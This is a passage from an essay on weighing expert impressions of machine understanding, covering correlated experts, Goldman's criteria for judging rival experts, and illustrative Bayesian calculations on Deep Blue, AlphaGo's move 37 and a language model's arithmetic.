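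For m independent experts it would be s²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This m is the effective number of experts. With ten experts and r = 0.6, it is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6. With a hundred experts it is only 1.66, and however many are added, it can't exceed 1/r, or about 1.67. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes upper bounds of this kind as "remarkably low".

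The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that they don't all lean in one direction. If all ten overrate machines by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that error. If errors also follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, we can weigh the combined evidence by raising a single expert's ratio to the power m. For yes-or-no verdicts this is only an approximation, but it shows roughly how much correlation weakens the evidence. Ten experts with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if they were independent, but only about 3 at r = 0.6.

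Nobody seems to have measured r for impressions of machines. The nearest figures come from *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which analysed 40 panels in which 698 specialists estimated 586 quantities whose true values were known or came out later. The average correlation between experts was 0.39, at which ten experts would count as about 2.2 independent ones. These experts shared training and literature but were not all reacting to a single event, so r may well be higher among people who all watched one famous move.

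Cooke also gives reasons to treat the formula only as a guide. Some of the experts' percentage errors were so large that the average never settled as he added more forecasts, whereas it would have settled if the errors were normally distributed. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel would do, and his advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds".

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson may treat experts as independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person, so independence is a poor default assumption. The 241 language models surveyed in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) are an extreme case. The paper warns that their answers are not independent judgements because they probably echo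 the same training data, including published polls of experts.

Agreement counts for more when the experts took different routes, as the two teams that studied arithmetic inside language models did.

### A near-even split

About half of the specialists surveyed in 2022 agreed that a text-only model could understand language. This doesn't show that the truth lies somewhere in the middle, because the specialists may have disagreed only about what "understand" means. Suppose that 51 out of 100 researchers take it to mean having internal states that represent the subject and affect the model's output, while the other 49 take it to mean having experiences. All 100 could believe that models have such states but no experiences, and the vote would still be 51 to 49.

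Lin thinks something like this lies behind both the slogan that language models think like humans and the opposite slogan that they understand nothing. Both leave out the possibility that a model has a good deal of functional understanding in limited areas without anything like human experience.

The survey results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Michael and colleagues found that 58% of men and 37% of women agreed with the statement, a gap that is hard to explain by differences in their evidence about the models. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in several fields. Only 29% called current systems intelligent, fewer than said the same of ants. Yet only about a third said that the systems lack understanding. Højer and colleagues see this as a change since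 2022, but leaving "understanding" off a list of missing abilities is a weaker claim than saying that a model understands.

Experts can also split because they really disagree about one well-defined claim. If the two camps are equally large, reliable and independent, their likelihood ratios cancel, and an outsider who began at 10% should stay at 10% rather than move towards 50%.

### Goldman's tests for a layperson

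Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

A layperson often can't check an expert's premises, but can sometimes see who handles the debate better. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. In disputes about machines, the most useful sign is whether the expert has explained why a system without the claimed property could not have produced the same output, which neither Kasparov in 1997 nor Lemoine in 2022 did well.

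Agreement among experts still counts as evidence after a discount for shared sources. Credentials support claims about competence, since a grandmaster earned the title by beating people, but they carry much less weight for claims about inner workings. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. No field yet has an agreed method for detecting understanding in a machine, so no degree can certify that someone has mastered one.

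Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson in 2000 could not check a prediction that an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day could. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. Track records work well for forecasts of what models will be able to do, and for guesses about mechanisms that researchers can later check with logs or interventions. They don't work for claims about consciousness, because there is no later observation that would let everyone check whether the claims were right.

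*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to this approach, doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement this way, though it agrees that they have little hope of settling the technical question themselves. In disputes about machines, an outsider can sometimes avoid this problem by asking whether anyone has run the decisive test, rather than choosing which expert to believe.

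### Interests and changes of mind

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, such as companies paying for studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, readers should treat a favourable report funded by a drug company as weaker evidence than an unfavourable one.

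People on both sides of the debate about machine understanding have something to gain. A company that sells a language model benefits if the public believes the model understands, and its employees may own shares. Critics have books to sell and reputations that depend on the models' limits, and LeCun is building a rival kind of system. Kasparov had his title and pride to protect, and IBM had its publicity.

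Højer and colleagues found the same pattern in research goals. The 16% of researchers who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent, while those who studied technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly. The goals may not have caused the opinions, since people who expect machines to become intelligent may choose to build them. A researcher's field is a poor guide to their interests, because those who gave their field as "AI" were among the most sceptical.

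A stake in the answer lowers the ratio by making an expert more likely to be convinced by a machine that doesn't understand. Suppose an expert with no stake would be convinced by 80% of machines that understand and 40% of those that don't, a ratio of 2. If a stake raises these rates to 90% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio is still above 1, so the expert's motive is no evidence that the claim is false. A statement against the speaker's interests should get a higher ratio than usual.

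The value of an expert's change of mind as evidence depends on what caused it. Kasparov said in 2017 that Deep Blue had not cheated, after modern engines had reproduced its moves. The admission was awkward for him, and he could point to his reasons. In 1997, however, he had switched between believing that he faced a new kind of intelligence and believing that a human was helping the machine, on much the same evidence. Those convictions were incompatible, so his sense of certainty was wrong at least once.

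It would also be a mistake to count an expert who changed their mind as two witnesses, or to overlook that a change of mind is more newsworthy than a view held for twenty years. Readers hear about Hofstadter's alarm partly because he reversed his position.

### Three cases in numbers

The probabilities below are illustrative. Their purpose is to show which number a reader would have to dispute to reach a different answer.

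**Kasparov's suspicion.** Kasparov suspected that a person helped Deep Blue choose its moves in game 2. The starting probability here is 5%. Nautilus' *The Chess Cheat in the 21st Century* (2022) recalls one precedent, the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century "automaton" with a chess master hidden inside. If Kasparov would become suspicious in 80% of cases with human help, and in 50% of cases where a secretive opponent's machine beat him with unexpected moves and no help, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, which is within the range that Smerdon's players achieved. His suspicion then raises the probability to about 8%.

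Later engines then choose the same surprising move. This removes Kasparov's reason for suspicion, that no computer would play that way, so his ratio drops to perhaps 1.1. A human helper might have found the move too, so the engines' choice is not direct evidence against help, but the logs are. Suppose that records consistent with the machine's moves would exist in 95% of cases without help and, because IBM could have edited them, in 20% of cases with it. The ratio for the logs is then 0.21, and the probability of help falls to about 1%.

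When a professional calls a Go move creative, we can read this as a claim that the move was unusual and at least as good as what a professional would have played. Everyone agrees that it was unusual, so only its quality is in doubt. We can start with a 50% chance that it was good, and assume that professionals would praise 70% of such moves if they were good and 35% if they were not, because winning makes doubtful moves look better. Praise is then twice as likely if the move was good, which raises the chance that it was good to 67%.

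Assume that a stronger engine rates 90% of good moves and 20% of bad ones as good, allowing for blind spots it shares with AlphaGo. Its favorable rating of move 37 has a ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability from 67% to 90%. For Lee's move 78, the same praise also gives 67%, but the engine shows Black keeping the lead. That result has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and lowers the probability to 20%. A professional who praises move 37 today has probably already seen the engine's rating, so the praise adds almost no further evidence.

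If "creative" instead means that AlphaGo had an idea in the way a person does, the praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the engine's analysis doesn't help.

**A researcher says that a language model understands arithmetic.** Suppose the researcher has seen Claude 3.5 Haiku add correctly and explain that it carried the one. The researcher's remark could mean that the model represents numbers internally and uses them to work out the answer. Suppose this claim starts with a probability of 50%. If 90% of models that work this way would convince the researcher, and 60% of those that don't, the researcher's impression has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability to 60%. An intervention then swaps one addition feature in the model for another, and the answer changes as predicted. If this would happen 80% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false,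 the likelihood ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 96%.

The remark could also mean that the model adds as pupils do, by carrying, which we can give a starting probability of 30%. A model that carries would give the school explanation perhaps 95% of the time, but one that doesn't would still give it 90% of the time, because it has read so many such explanations. The explanation therefore raises the probability only to about 31%. The attribution graph then shows one route that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit, with no carrying. If such a graph would appear for 10% of models that carry (because the method sometimes misrepresents a calculation) and 70% of those that don't, the probability falls to about 6%.

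| Claim | Before | After the impression | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person helped Deep Blue in game 2 | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| Move 37 was as good as a professional's choice | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Lee's move 78 was as good as a professional's choice | 50% | 67% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku represents and uses numbers when adding | 50% | 60% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying | 30% | 31% | 6% |

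Changing the starting probabilities changes the final ones, but not which evidence shifts them most. Someone who initially thought IBM 20% likely to cheat would still end up at about 5%. In the arithmetic case, the same experiments make one reading of the researcher's sentence more probable and the other less, so an outsider could not have used them without asking what the researcher meant.

### The case for trusting impressions more

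Ratios this low may seem to undervalue people who often notice a change before anyone can measure it. In 1996, Kasparov correctly felt that Deep Blue was playing differently from earlier computers. Experienced nurses recognised infections before the blood tests showed them. Eisma and colleagues recorded what their chess players said aloud and counted words such as "strange" and "weird". The players used these words most often against the weakened version of Stockfish. They had noticed its artificial mistakes, even though they often took it for a human.

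Tests also lag behind the systems they measure. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 62% of researchers said no adequate test of intelligence exists. Tests of generalisation, such as the ARC puzzles, had the most support, at 37%, but within two years a model had almost solved the second version of those puzzles. If outsiders wait for a good test of every new ability, they will always be late. Sometimes no test is possible, because a company won't release its logs or a decision is too urgent.

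These arguments give good reason to listen when an expert observes that something is odd, but they don't support the expert's explanation of it. The players who called the moves "strange" were right, but they were often wrong about who was making them. An impression can also justify an investigation when it is still too weak to justify belief. Suppose that discovering a real new ability would save a laboratory 100 hours of work, and that checking for it takes two hours. If the probability that the ability is real is 1%, the check saves one hour on average, so it isn't worth making. An expert's hunch with a ratio of 3 raises the probability only to about 3%, but the check now saves three hours on average, which is more than the two it takes.

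Each check also helps to show how often experts think they see something that isn't there, a figure that is usually missing. A laboratory that records every such hunch and what the investigation found will have that figure for its own experts after a few dozen checks.
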